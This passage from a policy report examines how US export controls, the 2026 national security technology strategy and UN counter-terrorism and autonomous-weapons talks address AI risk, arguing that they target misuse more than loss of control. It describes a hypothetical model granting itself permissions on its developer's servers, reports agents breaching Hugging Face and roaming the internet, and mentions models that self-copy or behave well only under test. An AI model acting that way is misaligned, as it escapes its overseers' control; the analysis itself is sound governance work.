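On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had been using Fable, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) explains that Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Legion told the court that losing the model was threatening its survival. A notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026),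 confirms that Legion dropped the suit once access had returned. No judge ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export. BIS's November rule on rented computing power does not depend on that question, because it requires a licence for the chips.

### The four checks

Officials described the danger as misuse, in which a foreign intelligence service would exploit a model's cyber skills after someone got around its safeguards. The June order does not name loss of control, and none of the government's stated reasons concerned a model acting on its own.

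The order was better targeted than most export rules because it directly instructed the developer, the only party that could change the model. But it required Anthropic to keep foreigners out until it had a licence, and the letter named no test that the models had to pass. The new safeguards came out of negotiation. The four House members had to ask what would lead the department to lift the requirement and who would decide.

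The order came three days after Fable's public release. Because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, it also affected internal deployment, which few rules do. But a team of only Americans could have kept using the model internally, with any permissions the team chose.

On public capacity, the government did have specialists. Kessler told Congress that judging the models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to another part of the Commerce Department. Rasser reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five developers to test models before release, with only about 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024. An export-control agency that also handles toxins and spacecraft could therefore draw on AI expertise from a specialist office. This is evidence against the idea that a grouped framework must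 leave nobody able to test a model, although 30 people is a small staff for the whole frontier industry.

In the test case, an unreleased model gives itself new permissions on its developer's servers. If the department had sent that developer the same letter, foreign engineers would have had to stop working with the model, while their American colleagues carried on and the model kept its new permissions. The developer would not have needed to switch the model off, as Anthropic did, because a company can check its employees' nationality much more easily than that of millions of customers.

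The department would probably not have sent a letter, because it would not have known about the incident. In June the warning came from an outside company with access to the model, but in the test case no outsider has access. The voluntary scheme leaves the same gap, because its 30 days of government access come before a planned release, and a developer can use a model internally for months without planning one. Tests of cyber skill are still relevant, since a model that is good at hacking is better able to evade its developer's controls. But they measure what a model can do, and the model in the test case is worrying because of how it used abilities its developer already knew it had.

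The Hugging Face incident, which was more serious than the test case, followed within weeks. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) reports that it involved a pre-release model. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) states that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A licence requirement for foreign users would not have stopped the models. In July, Ted Lieu, who had signed the House members' letter in June, co-sponsored a bill to let the federal government shut down such systems.

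### What became of the "repeatable process"?

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. It called this a temporary step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to one of its models too.

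The framework required by the June order was due by 1 August. On 4 August officials reviewed a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish it, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

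The administration finalised the framework in August and had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right had called for its publication. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner could not establish whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

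There are reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed test of hacking skill could help people who want to build a hacking model, and developers could use a published threshold to stay just below it. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which determine which companies get the best models first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The government has now used its process more than once, but outsiders cannot check whether it treats developers alike.

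### What the emerging-technology category contributed

The main argument for the power Lutnick used is its speed. Congress wrote the clause in 2018 without knowing which technologies would matter, and eight years later it took effect within hours on a model that nobody had foreseen. Defenders of grouped frameworks claim this advantage for acting early. Just Security observes that, without broader safety regulation for AI, the department may have had no option except one-off private orders. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed, losing two models for eighteen days was a small harm by comparison. But the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, over a minor flaw if Anthropic was right. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

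Most of the order's weaknesses came from export law. A statute that controlled only AI exports would also have distinguished between Americans and foreigners and raised the question of whether access is an export. Haste and secrecy seem to have contributed more to the order's vagueness than the grouping of AI with other technologies did. "Emerging technology" has no technical content, so officials could apply the clause to two models without specifying which ability made them dangerous. But BIS wrote precise limits for quantum computers when it took the time, and the thresholds under the June executive order, which covers only AI, are secret.

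Some evidence suggests that the administration, at least, treats the emerging-technology power as a substitute for a law on frontier AI. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An administration that can rely on this threat has less need to ask Congress for a statute. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

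Outside the administration, the episode had the opposite effect. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a process if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off, and Rasser called for a new review agency with its own emergency powers. Kessler's threat also has a legal weakness. When a company serves its models over the internet, the threat works only if access counts as an export, and the next company to receive such a letter may keep its lawsuit going until a court decides.

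## What do national security strategies say about AI?

A national security strategy affects what government agencies fund, study and prepare for. On 18 August 2026, two months after the order against Anthropic, the White House released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, which updates the US list of critical and emerging technologies (CET). It was the first White House document with this title since 1995, according to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026).

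The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires the White House's science office to write a strategy for science and innovation in support of each new national security strategy. The one written for President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy is therefore based on that document's goals, one of which is to remain "the world's most scientifically and technologically advanced and innovative country". A strategy written to support that goal is likely to focus on staying ahead of other countries.

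### What the August strategy names

The strategy covers AI extensively. Its 14 technology areas are divided into 87 subfields. "AI and autonomy" has 12 of these, more than any other area, while directed energy, which covers lasers and similar weapons, has three. Four subfields under other headings also mention AI. The strategy also lists AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, alongside undersea and space technology, and as one of three "potentially transformative" technologies, alongside biotechnology and quantum information. If the strategy omits a danger from AI, that is not because other technologies took up the space.

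The 12 subfields include abilities such as planning, products such as large language models, and military uses such as "autonomous command and control". A few concern whether people stay in charge. "Interpretability and control" combines the study of what happens inside a model with ways to keep it within limits. "Autonomous agent identification and authentication" covers ways to tell which agent is acting and whether it is authorized to act. An official who wanted to fund research on the test case, in which a model gives itself permissions, could cite either subfield.

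The word "control" is undefined, however, and has several meanings. In the entry on hypersonic missiles, the "control" in "aerodynamics and control" means steering, while "command and control" means directing military forces. "Interpretability and control" probably refers to supervising AI models, but a project to make drones follow orders more reliably might also qualify.

The sentence that comes closest to mentioning loss of control is that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". AGI usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The biotechnology threat is described more specifically, as adversaries possibly developing engineered weapons, but there is no indication of who or what would be threatening in the case of AGI. The threats could include loss of control, but they could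 also include China building AGI first.

The second reading fits the rest of the document better, because most of the dangers the document describes come from foreign governments. It says potential adversaries invest heavily in advanced technology, try to steal American research, exploit supply chains and could use Americans' personal data to train AI. It does not mention loss of control, by name or by description, and "fundamentally new threats" is too general to count as a mention.

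A security strategy can cover dangers other than enemies. This one also says the country should prepare for disease outbreaks, severe space weather and orbital debris, none of which requires a hostile actor. Debris is an especially useful comparison for AI because it comes largely from spacefaring countries' own satellites and rockets, and the strategy calls for technology to clean it up. A similar line about AI would have fitted into the document without changing its purpose or its list. The strategy has no such line, even though OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face the month before. The text may have been nearly finished by then.

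### Leadership as protection

The document acknowledges that young technologies may create new strategic threats and calls for the country to be resilient to them, but adds that this "cannot mean halting technological progress". It recommends that the United States lead in these technologies, so that a breakthrough is less likely to take it by surprise.

Keeping a lead in AI is a sensible response to surprise, because a country with the leading laboratories sees new abilities early and has people who understand them. In December 2026, the US government learned of new cryptographic weaknesses from two American companies and could warn its own networks before the public announcement. A leader can also delay a risky model more easily than a country that is trying to catch up.

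Leadership in AI is a weaker answer to the risk of losing control of it. New kinds of failure can probably occur first in the laboratory that trains the most capable model, so the leading country may face the hazard first. US leadership could still be safer if rivals would be more careless, or if the United States used its lead to make models easier to control. The strategy does not argue that rivals would be more careless, and it gives no instruction to use the lead in this way.

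Two other ideas in the document could apply to AI, though it does not apply them that way. The document approves of "cooperative mutual restraint" where it denies rivals an advantage and saves the United States money, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. It also asks agencies to assess where restraint on emerging technologies would serve American interests, which would allow an agency to propose limits on some kinds of AI.

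The other idea is redundancy. The strategy calls for critical systems to have backups that do not share the same weaknesses, so that the systems fail gradually instead of all at once. Its example is the American nuclear deterrent, which relies on submarines, land-based missiles and bombers so that no single breakthrough could defeat all three. Developers could apply the same principle to supervising AI agents. If one AI model monitors another of the same design, a flaw they share could defeat the check, whereas a hard limit on permissions would still work. But the strategy describes a system that can withstand "adversary action or natural disaster", which does not cover a model that misbehaves on its developer's servers.

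### What the strategy requires

Almost all the strategy's instructions are for federal agencies, and most use the word "should". None requires an AI developer to test a model, restrict its permissions or report an incident. The strategy's responses to the vaguer dangers are also vaguer.

| Danger in the strategy | Main response |
|---|---|
| Foreign theft of research | Vet research proposals, track who receives federal money and refuse it to high-risk organisations |
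| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Produce more at home, find substitute materials and buy from trusted partners |
| Biological attack or disease outbreak | Improve detection and speed up the distribution of treatments |
| New threats from AGI | Lead in AI |

Several instructions would reduce existing requirements. Agencies are to remove burdensome regulations, make more use of waivers, including for testing and evaluation, and stop advisory boards from imposing de facto requirements. They should also encourage researchers to "fail fast" and, in some cases, reverse "overly risk-averse cultures" in federally funded research. Agencies should cut rules "while protecting safety and security".

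The advice to fail fast is one place where covering 14 technologies at once could do harm. It suits an engineer testing a new alloy, because the failed sample stays in the laboratory, but an AI agent with internet access can fail on somebody else's computer, as several did in 2026. A strategy for AI alone might have distinguished between these cases, but it might equally have repeated the advice, since the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 also favours fewer rules. The administration's preference for deregulation therefore explains the advice at least as plausibly as the grouping of technologies does.

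The strategy is more helpful on building technical capacity in government. It encourages agencies to hire technical experts, borrow them from companies and universities, drop unnecessary degree requirements and speed up security clearances. It also describes a team led by the FBI in which quantum specialists and security professionals work together to protect quantum research from spies. This is evidence that a framework covering many technologies can still make room for specialists in one. For AI, the strategy mentions a planned centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. Neither the quantum team nor the planned centre is responsible for examining unreleased AI models.

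The strategy's most practical benefit for AI safety may be funding. Under the strategy, agencies should give every listed area a dedicated place in their research, and federal funding should support work that is too unprofitable for companies. Some interpretability research fits that description because a method for understanding models would benefit every developer, including those that did not pay for it. An agency could use the strategy to justify an interpretability grant, but it could also ignore the subfield, because the strategy assigns it no sum and lists subfields as examples of each area's scope.

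### Earlier lists and other governments

The 2025 National Security Strategy is more general. It groups AI with biotechnology and quantum computing, and its goal is for American technology and standards in these fields to "drive the world forward". The August paper also takes its three battlefield priorities from the strategy. The paper aims for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space but only for "competitive advantage" in AI, perhaps because the AI race seemed closer. In both documents, the goals for AI are about winning that race.

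The earlier CET lists suggest that a list can mention safety without changing its form. The White House named AI without any subfields in the first list, in 2020, and added subfields two years later.

| List | Technology areas | AI subfields closest to safety or control |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | None, because the list had no subfields |
| 2022 | 19 | Safe and/or secure AI |
| 2024 | 18 | AI assurance and assessment techniques; technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security and responsible use |
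| 2026 | 14 | Interpretability and control; adversarial robustness and AI security; autonomous agent identification and authentication |

The 2026 list dropped the word "safety" from its AI entry, which is consistent with the Trump administration's dislike of the term. The new wording is arguably closer to describing loss of control, because "safety" could refer to anything from biased hiring software to a faulty car. The 2026 list also merged AI with autonomous systems, which had been a separate area on all three earlier lists. Drones and language models now share an entry, though they raise different concerns.

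NATO went further by following its general technology strategy with strategies for specific technologies. Its defence ministers endorsed a strategy for emerging and disruptive technologies in February 2021, and the alliance's priorities now include AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology, biotechnology and hypersonics. NATO adopted a separate AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in 2024. The AI strategy's governability principle requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This principle addresses danger from the allies' own technology, but it applies to AI they use for defence and would not cover a company's unreleased general-purpose model.

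Britain's National Security Strategy of June 2025 treats technology largely as a matter of building sovereign capabilities, while a separate body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The strategy therefore matters less for the risk of losing control of AI than it would in a country without such an institute.

American intelligence agencies assess worldwide threats for Congress every year, but they are poorly placed to fill the gap. They mainly study foreign governments and groups, so they would not normally learn of an accident inside a Californian company unless the company reported it or a foreign power was involved.

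### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, six weeks after the August strategy, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had told the UN General Assembly the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

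Before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the name already had another meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The order instead uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, and so includes spam filters.

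The executive order that rebranded AI as "super intelligence" changed no duty for AI developers. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that it changes terminology but not the scope of federal law. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and only the officials who write letters, reports and web pages have something new to do. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the White House also presented an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

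Even officials have not fully adopted the name "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both that term and "AI" on government websites in early December. The State Department, for example, describes its supply-chain initiative Pax Silica as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

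The new name could still make safety policy less clear. Federal writers used to have one word for ordinary AI and another for a future system more capable than people. If an agency now warns about "Super Intelligence", readers cannot tell from the word alone which it means. Agencies can still use the August strategy's term, AGI, and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

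So far, the order's new name for AI has not brought the hazard of losing control of it into federal regulation. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing power adopts the name but justifies its controls only by hostile uses of AI. A name that evokes a mind greater than our own might be expected to make officials think about losing control, and Trump joked in December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful. But a single rule within two months of the order is very little evidence of how much labels matter.

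A change in the law could matter more. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the proposal must also address possible changes to existing laws that refer to AI. No proposed definition appears to have been public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

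If Congress kept the old definition under the new name, nothing would change for developers. A definition limited to the most capable models would create a federal legal category for frontier AI, to which Congress could later attach duties. But laws on AI research and technical standards rely on the current broad definition, so if it were narrowed, they might no longer cover ordinary systems. Wiley expects the proposal to draw on Kratsios's September remarks to the UN Security Council, which promoted American technology and described efforts on model testing, cybersecurity and harmful uses. Those priorities do not suggest a definition that would lead to strict regulation.

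### Would a separate strategy for AI be better?

Before the August document appeared, some supporters of the administration wanted AI to have its own security strategy. Mahmood (2026) argued for one in May in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. Mahmood rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism" and wants American dominance in AI, not simply stricter safety rules.

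The argument rests on features that make AI hard to handle with general policy. Nobody knows when AI will acquire the most dangerous abilities. Attackers may gain more from it than defenders, since making a deadly virus could cost far less than protecting a population against it. Mahmood puts the average time for models that anyone can download to catch up with the frontier at about three months, somewhat shorter than the AI Security Institute found on cyber tasks. No major AI company has good enough security to stop a capable foreign government from stealing its models or secretly planting malicious behaviour in them.

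Under Mahmood's strategy, the government would build its own understanding of AI, speed up American development and adoption, keep advanced AI away from adversaries, and prepare for emergencies such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic. It would develop ways to track and possibly disable dangerous projects abroad, and require foreign adversaries to prove by technical means that they were not using AI to threaten American lives.

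Mahmood's proposal goes further than the August strategy on public capacity. Mahmood wants named agencies to test frontier models independently and to know about dangerous abilities as they develop. These agencies might discover that a model evades its developer's controls, provided they could see it before release. The proposal does not specify what access companies would have to give.

Having a strategy for AI alone makes surprisingly little difference to how loss of control is treated. Mahmood warns that, as more capable agents take on more important work, "the potential for large-scale malfunction grows". That is more direct than anything about AI in the August strategy, and it concerns systems that Americans themselves deploy. But none of the proposal's specific measures deals with malfunction. Its emergency plans are for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the dangerous projects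 it would track are foreign. Like the August strategy, Mahmood's proposal mostly treats AI as something that enemies might steal, sabotage or use. This suggests that the habits of national security policy explain the lack of measures against malfunction better than the grouping of AI with other technologies does.

A reasonable defence of the August strategy is that such a document ranks priorities and leaves hazards to more detailed plans. The document argues that concentrating on a few priorities makes a strategy affordable, and it promises that the White House's science office and the National Security Council will coordinate separate strategies or plans for the listed technologies. NATO's experience supports this division of labour, since its AI strategy followed its general one within eight months and covered unintended behaviour. If the United States produces a good plan for AI, it will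 matter little that the general strategy devoted half a sentence to the threats from AGI.

The August strategy leaves some hazards for later, but it does cover engineered weapons, outbreaks and orbital debris. Each detailed plan should explain how to advance the strategy in its own field and "account for competitor moves and countermoves". A team writing the AI plan could add a section on models that escape their developers' control, and the phrase "interpretability and control" would give it a reason to. But the instructions don't require such a section, and the strategy sets no deadline for the plan.

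## What do United Nations processes say about AI?

The United Nations addresses AI mainly in its counterterrorism work, in talks about weapons, and in two new bodies that deal only with AI. Diplomats working on terrorism and weapons have used the phrase "emerging technologies" for years. Very little of what they produce is binding, but governments draw on it when they write laws, and UN offices use it to choose projects.

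### A tool for terrorists and for states

The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopted the Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy by consensus in 2006. The strategy's four pillars are dealing with the conditions in which terrorism spreads, preventing and combating it, helping states do so, and protecting human rights. According to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* (2026), the Assembly reviews the strategy periodically to keep it current with new threats. Each review ends in a long resolution.

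The UN General Assembly's *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* (2023), the result of the strategy's eighth review, expresses concern that terrorists might use new and emerging technologies such as AI, 3D printing, virtual assets (including cryptocurrencies) and drones. The same paragraph asks states to consider further measures to prevent such use. The next paragraph asks UN offices to help states with the challenges and opportunities that new technologies bring to preventing terrorism.

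These technologies have little in common except that a terrorist could use them. A 3D printer can make parts for a gun, a cryptocurrency can hide a payment, a drone can carry a bomb and a language model can write propaganda. Grouping them this way is sensible in a document about terrorism, but because the list covers only what terrorists could use, it leaves out a model that acts without anyone directing it.

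The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee had met in India in October 2022 to discuss the same subject, and its members unanimously adopted the *Delhi Declaration*. The declaration covers the internet and social media, new payment and fundraising methods, and drones. It was adopted a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

*Global Governance of Emerging Technologies*, a Just Security essay on the Security Council's approach, helps explain the omission. It says that terrorist groups rarely adopt a technology early and mostly adapt commercially available products. A committee that follows what terrorists use will therefore address a technology late, and an unreleased frontier model would be among the last things it considered.

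The declaration did lead to more specific work. The committee adopted the non-binding Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones in 2023 and the Algiers Guiding Principles on payment technologies in 2025. Supporters of grouped frameworks can fairly cite this as an example of a broad text leading to narrower ones, though neither set of principles is about AI.

In February 2026 the UN's counter-terrorism office launched a guide to AI for people who work to prevent violent extremism. According to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *PVE Day* (2026), the guide covers how extremists already misuse AI, where AI can help prevention, which human rights risks to manage, and how an organisation can supervise its own use. A workbook includes a template for assessing the risks of an AI system. Small Wars Journal's *AI and PCVE* (2026) adds that the guide requires a documented risk assessment before an organisation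 starts using a system, and continuous human oversight afterwards. It also reports that the guide's survey of 120 practitioners in 45 countries found fewer than a quarter using AI.

The guide is about AI alone, yet the UN's description gives AI the same two roles as the grouped texts do, as something that extremists exploit and their opponents can use. Officials described AI in much the same way when the heads of national counter-terrorism agencies met in New York at the end of June. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of their session on emerging technologies, China's delegate warned about terrorists' use of AI and called for training and infrastructure for "AI-based counterterrorism". The head of the United Arab Emirates' cyber security council came a little closer to a different danger when he said that without strong institutions and skilled people, even the most advanced systems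 "may themselves become a point of vulnerability", but he was probably thinking of attackers who might exploit them.

The texts' subject, terrorism, therefore explains their focus on misuse better than their grouping of AI with drones and cryptocurrencies does. None of them would apply to the test case, in which a developer's unreleased model gives itself permissions on the company's servers. They would be relevant if a terrorist group deliberately set a highly autonomous system loose. The harm would begin as misuse and could become loss of control, but by then a law against terrorism could punish the group without stopping the system.

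The UN has money and staff for counter-terrorism. *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) counts 46 UN entities and outside partners in the field, and more than $400 million in contributions to the counter-terrorism office since 2017. The money pays for work such as advice, training and border software. Testing a frontier model would require different specialists and the developer's cooperation.

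### How a dispute over other matters froze the text on AI

The ninth review, in 2026, was a chance to update the paragraph on AI. Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (2026) reports that many states wanted a substantial revision and were at first willing to negotiate on new technology. Some of its authors belong to or work for a coalition of human rights groups. In January, instead of the previous October, the General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors from Finland and Morocco who ran the talks. Delegations then proposed changes to nearly every paragraph and about 30 new paragraphs on subjects ranging from border security to hate speech and gaming.

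States that agreed on little else wanted to say more about AI. In the final debate, according to the United Nations transcript, Egypt's delegate complained that the negotiators had rejected proposals from Islamic countries, which included warnings about terrorists' use of AI. The United States circulated its own draft on 8 June, cutting the resolution to 55 paragraphs. Saul (2026) reports in *A House Divided* that this draft kept, and in some respects expanded, the provisions on AI, biometrics, watch lists and passenger data. The draft also lost the support of most of America's usual allies because it removed references to privacy, surveillance, gender and human rights.

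The two ambassadors eventually gave up on a new text and put forward the 2023 resolution again, without two paragraphs on COVID-19. Every earlier review had ended in consensus, but this time the United States called for a vote. On 1 July the Assembly adopted the resolution by 140 votes to 3, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against. Japan abstained but said it had meant to vote in favour.

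The American delegate called the resolution "bloated, outdated" and objected to references to gender, diversity programmes and the UN's development goals that she considered unnecessary. Israel complained that the text had barely changed since June 2023, although terrorists had continued to exploit emerging technologies. South Africa voted in favour but regretted the missed chance to take account of disruptive technologies. The next review is due in 2029, so a paragraph about AI from 2023 will probably stand for six years.

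Because the negotiators had to settle a single text, disagreement about gender and human rights also blocked changes on AI. This is a disadvantage of putting many subjects in one document, but listing AI beside 3D printing and drones did not cause the problem. The paragraph would have stayed unchanged even if it had mentioned only AI, as long as it remained in the same resolution.

A separate resolution on terrorists' use of AI might have avoided some of the disputes, such as those over the UN's development goals, but not the one about surveillance. There is also little reason to think that a successful review would have dealt with loss of control, because the AI proposals that delegates described were about terrorists. The review's failure may also have little practical effect, since the UN's counter-terrorism office published its guide on AI without waiting for new wording.

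### Would new AI clauses have been an improvement?

Before the talks on updating the U.N. counterterrorism strategy, staff of Privacy International and Statewatch, two groups that monitor surveillance, set out their objections in Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*. They wanted the strategy to tell states not to use AI systems that violate human rights law, and to require states to check for such violations before and during use, rather than make general calls for measures against terrorists' use of AI.

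They object partly because states have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. A government that calls its critics terrorists can present surveillance of them as a measure against terrorist technology. Many laws that would otherwise limit such surveillance contain exceptions for national security. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes.

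One of their examples is goTravel, software the UN offers states for screening air passengers. Public information suggests that it does not use AI, but the UN has indicated that the next version might. The UN also gave legal advice to Azerbaijan, which has imprisoned journalists and political activists, on its own passenger-screening system. The two groups argue that the UN's help may have made the system look legitimate. They do not claim that the software, which was not yet running there, led to the arrests.

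There is a precedent for clauses that give states new powers before anyone has agreed on limits. In 2017 the Security Council required all states to develop systems for collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints, to identify terrorists. It told them to do this responsibly and in line with human rights law, but no binding international regime for biometrics existed then or exists now. Voluntary guidance on safeguards came later. The Council was responding to attacks by people who had returned from fighting in Syria and Iraq, and its members judged that threat greater than the risk of abuse.

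Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, sees the repeat of the 2023 text as partly a success, because it avoided giving states stronger powers without matching safeguards. Saul has a stake in this, since the American draft would also have dropped the reference to the rapporteur's mandate. Amnesty International's *CSO Coalition on Human Rights and Counter-Terrorism Statement* describes the result less favourably, as five years with almost no substantive updates. The advocates kept out a text they feared, but they did not remove the 2023 wording they already disliked, which calls in general terms for more measures against terrorists' use of AI.

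Abuse by a government is a form of misuse, and prohibiting more uses would do little about a model that evades its developer's controls. Some of the remedies could help with both misuse and loss of control. An independent auditor checking a border agency's AI system for discrimination might also notice that the system behaves differently when examined. The advocates want such checks throughout a system's life, so the checks would start before most rules in export control or product law apply. But they want them for systems that states use against terrorism, not for every frontier model.

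### Talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's longest discussion of controlling AI is about weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 its members agreed to discuss "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The members met informally from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts.

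The group's full name still refers to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The wording probably made agreement easier, because governments could join without conceding that such weapons existed or should be banned. In practice the group discusses weapons that select and attack targets, whatever software they run on, so it does not have to divide its attention among quantum computers, biotechnology and AI.

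Since 2023, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has been tasked with drawing up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, 2026). Le Poidevin (2026) reported in March that 128 states would discuss the text and that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, considered progress urgent. At the group's last session, Türkiye's delegate described the work as at "the threshold of consensus" and left the next mandate to the treaty's review conference in November, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to another transcript (United Nations, 2026).

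Before that conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 members of the convention. A year earlier, only 42 states had made a joint statement to that effect. In 2025, 156 states also backed a General Assembly resolution that, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), called on the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

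This much support does not guarantee a treaty, because the convention works by consensus and a single member can block a decision. The November conference could extend the talks, start negotiations or let the mandate lapse. The choice matters less for loss of control over frontier AI than for weapons, since even a binding agreement under this convention would regulate only weapons.

### What "human control" means

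Diplomats have argued for years about how to describe the role people must play. Some prefer "meaningful human control", while the group's drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the second wording, the amount of control depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A ship's defensive gun that fires only at incoming missiles on the open sea might need less supervision than a drone searching a city for fighters.

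In this context, human control concerns decisions to use force and who answers for them. A commander can keep control of an autonomous weapon without approving every shot. The drafts have included limits on the types of target and on the area and length of an operation. These limits are meant to let people apply the laws of war, which require them to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm.

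Some of the same problems arise with frontier models. Armed forces need to know whether a system will behave in battle as it did in tests, and to be able to stop it. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes discussions in early 2026 in which some participants wanted to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation proposed banning unpredictable weapons. Such a ban could keep many frontier models out of weapons, because developers discover some of these models' abilities only after training.

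The weapons talks have also covered the stages before a weapon is used. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that assessing and reducing risks should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any weapon that uses these technologies. States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check, while they are still studying or developing a new weapon, whether it would be lawful. This timing is much closer to what loss of control requires than the timing of export rules is.

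A weapon can be outside human control without what AI researchers call "loss of control". A loitering drone might choose and attack a target that no person has approved, as its makers designed it to. An army could solve that problem by requiring an officer to confirm each target, but that requirement would not stop a software company's general-purpose model from copying itself to another server.

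Both problems arise if an army uses a general-purpose model to recommend targets. A person might approve every strike and still depend on a model that hides its errors or behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. The group's approach would cover part of this problem if the model were part of an autonomous weapon, but a model that only advised a human operator might fall outside the talks.

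### Military AI beyond weapons

The General Assembly has begun to deal with these other uses separately. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on AI in the military domain, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, particularly on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. Another resolution in 2025 provided for informal discussions in Geneva.

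This work is broad enough to cover an army's planning software, its cyber tools or a model that advises its commanders. A delegation could raise the risk of such a system acting against its operators' intentions. The resolutions are about AI alone, so drones and 3D printers take up none of their text. But they place no duties on the companies that train frontier models, and they do not cover companies with no military customers.

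### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

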